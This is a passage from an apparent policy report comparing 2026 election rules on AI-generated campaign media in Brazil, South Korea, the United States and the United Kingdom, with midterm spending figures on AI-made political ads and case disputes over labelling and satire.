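Parties used the deepfake ban in lawsuits. Brasil de Fato's *TSE discute limites para uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições* (2026) reports that the justices met on 18 August 2026, two days after the official campaign began, to discuss the limits of AI use, and that the debate centred on one video. Two weeks later the court took up the scope of the ban in a judgment that could affect more than 50 cases. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026) mentions videos that simulated political endorsements and polls that did not exist. The number of cases counts lawsuits, not deepfakes, so it doesn't measure how much fake material stayed online. About five weeks before the vote, the justices were still settling what the ban meant, more than two years after they had adopted it.

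Cases that continue after the campaign move slowly in Brazil too. On 8 May 2026, 19 months after the October 2024 election, the TSE (2026) rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, who had stood for mayor of Fortaleza, in a dispute over a deepfake on a social network. So the duty to remove content at once probably protects voters more than the threat of a later judgment, although politicians fear losing a seat much more than a fine.

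The rule on voting advice was harder to enforce. Of the four countries, only Brazil addresses general-purpose chatbots. Providers must prevent them from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates, even when a user asks. This would prohibit rankings like those Liberties got from chatbots in Hungary. An answer of this kind breaks the rule, whatever the provider intended.

In April, however, chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?", according to an AFP report in The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The election lawyer Fernando Neisser told Courthouse News that the court had no arrangement with OpenAI yet and probably would not have one by October. In late July the court set out what internet companies had to put in their election compliance plans, and TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) expressly includes generative AI services and chatbots. The court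 could then check those plans, but the companies had only about two months to change products they run worldwide.

### What the Brazilian rules cost in free expression

*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a joint note from three Brazilian civil society and research groups, finds both important advances and problems in the 2026 resolution. The blackout is easy to defend because nobody has time to rebut last-minute fakes. But it also bans a good deal of harmless speech, since a labelled AI-generated cartoon of a minister is as unlawful as a forged confession.

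The rule on disputed recordings worries me-too imitators less than it should worry journalists.

If someone challenges a recording and there is reason to suspect manipulation, a court can require the publisher to prove that it is genuine. The accuser no longer has to prove that a suspicious recording is fake, and another country that copies the rule may notice only this benefit. But a newspaper with a real secret recording of a candidate could have to choose between exposing its source and losing the case.

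The ban on automated promotion also covers true statements. The justice quoted in the court's bulletin stressed that nobody may use bots to boost campaign content, whether it is fake or not. The limit on chatbots also has drawbacks, because voters can't get a quick comparison of candidates from them, and a cautious company may block factual questions too.

### South Korea: a ban for 90 days

South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans making or spreading AI-generated sound, images or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote if the material is hard to tell from reality. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March. Before the 90-day period, campaigners may use such material if they label it as artificial. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

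The ban covers unpaid posts by private supporters, so the maker of Riverland's hospital video could not use having acted alone and without pay as a defence. It does not cover written text, ordinary text chatbots or voter scores. Its test is also narrower than Brazil's, since it allows cartoons that nobody could mistake for real footage.

South Korea's National Election Commission counted 388 violations in the 2024 parliamentary campaign and more than 10,000 in the 2025 presidential campaign, and mostly responded by asking for the posts to be deleted. Part of the increase may be due to a more thorough search. The deepfake ban did not stop people from making deepfakes, but it gave officials clear grounds for removing them without first proving that a video was defamatory or had misled anyone.

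The ban's clarity also makes it blunt. In 2022 Yoon Suk Yeol's presidential campaign openly used an AI double of him to answer voters' questions. Today that would be illegal in the last 90 days before an election, even with a label. Parties lose a legitimate way of campaigning when most voters are paying attention, and an ordinary person who posts a convincing parody risks a criminal record.

### The United States: state laws and free speech

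No federal statute regulates AI in American campaign advertisements. The clearest federal rule is a February 2024 decision by the Federal Communications Commission that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Calls that use them to reach mobile phones therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent. The commission later fined the consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over calls that imitated Joe Biden and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges. The commission's decision limits AI callers like "Ashley" but does not cover the text bots that campaigns now prefer.

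The rest is up to the states, and by June 2026 more than 30 had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most, such as New Mexico's and Mississippi's, require a visible or audible notice on deepfakes. Maryland and Texas prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia let the person shown sue over the use of their likeness. Some states leave enforcement to the candidate who appears in the fake, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

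Kansas and Missouri do not require a notice on AI advertisements, although such advertisements ran there in races from the US Senate to a state House seat (Higginbotham, 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). Few of these laws cover chatbots. One exception is a Californian statute, in force since 2019, which forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. It covers websites and apps, so it probably does not cover text messages.

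Wiley reports that courts overturned California's and Hawaii's laws because they failed to exempt satire, in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The California case involved Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. California's law allowed labelled satire, but the label had to be so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. The rulings do not make every AI notice unconstitutional, but they require states to leave room for satire, and a campaign accused of deception can then claim that it was joking.

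### What the midterm figures measure

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, kept a running count of AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms. The table combines the group's September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), with October figures from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) and a later total from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The later total appears to continue the same count.

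| Date of count | AI-made advertisements found | Estimated spending | Share with no AI notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |
| Published 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

In the whole 2024 cycle the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending. The dollar figures are the tracking firm AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on each advertisement, not what they paid for AI, so an advertisement counts in full even if AI supplied only a shot of two people shaking hands. The October total was less than 1.5% of all campaign advertising, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion in late October, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

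The researchers searched for advertisements with an AI notice, followed news reports and had their own staff look for signs of AI. They call the result an undercount, since many uses of AI leave no visible trace. The method probably also makes campaigns look more open than they were, because advertisements with a notice are the easiest to find. In September, advertisements without a notice made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so those with more money behind them were less likely to carry one.

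The 73% figure is not the share of advertisers who broke the law. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, notes that the advertisements ran in 34 states and that only 30 states require any notice. Many state laws also cover only realistic or deceptive fakes of a person, so an AI-generated sunset needs no label in those states. Measuring compliance would require sorting the 220 advertisements by state and checking each against that state's definition.

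Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the advertisements in the October count and Democrats for 12%. A stricter rule would therefore have mainly affected Republicans, which probably makes it harder to pass. Voters were less divided than the parties' consultants. In a survey by the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice.

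### Blakeman, Paxton and the limits of a notice

New York requires a notice on "materially deceptive media" in political communications, except for parody and satire. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, posted at least 17 videos that appeared to contain AI material between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Hughes (2026) reports in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* that the videos showed Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, basketball players and *South Park* characters. Many had an AI notice at the end, but some had none.

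On 10 August the state's Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, complained to the Board of Elections and argued that Blakeman should not receive public matching funds for such advertisements. Blakeman's campaign had already called them clear satire. That is a good defence for the *South Park* figures but a weaker one for a 43-second video in which a realistic Hochul and Mamdani introduce themselves and walk through a park. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes small text naming Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, with no mention of AI. More than six weeks after the complaint, the Associated Press was still reporting the breach as an allegation. Whatever the board decides, the case shows that the satire exception courts insist on shifts the dispute from whether a video was labelled to whether it was satire.

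An AI notice can also appear late, as in an advertisement from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, which showed the notice only after 20 seconds. The advertisement featured an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal reports that the script put real remarks by Talarico in an absurd scene, whereas Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. An official would also find it hard to decide whether the advertisement was meant to deceive voters, since two reporters describe it so differently. A labelling rule avoids that question, provided it also specifies when the label must appear, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring it at first exposure.

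Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that AI advertisements may influence people even when they recognise the AI, or may lead them to stop believing anything at all. Labels do little about the first problem, and they may make the second worse if viewers assume that unlabelled videos are genuine and then learn that most AI advertisements carry no label.

### The United Kingdom: a name on unpaid posts

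Since November 2023, the UK's Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an imprint, a statement of who promoted it and on whose behalf. The rule is not specific to AI. It applies to anyone who places paid material, and to unpaid material from parties, candidates, holders of elected office and registered campaign groups, but not to private individuals who post their own opinions.

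Britain's rule closes the EU's responsibility gap for a party's own unpaid posts by placing the duty on the promoter. The Riverland Party would have to put its name on a picture that its staff made and posted on its own page. The two Dutch MPs behind the Timmermans images would probably have had to name themselves too, because they held elected office.

But an imprint identifies the speaker but doesn't show whether the scene is real. A forged video of a rival leader could comply if it carried the party's name, and a supporter's video would need no name. Anonymous pages like the Dutch one would still be hard to trace. However, the rule restricts free expression very little, because it bans no content, leaves private citizens alone, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a joke is obvious enough.
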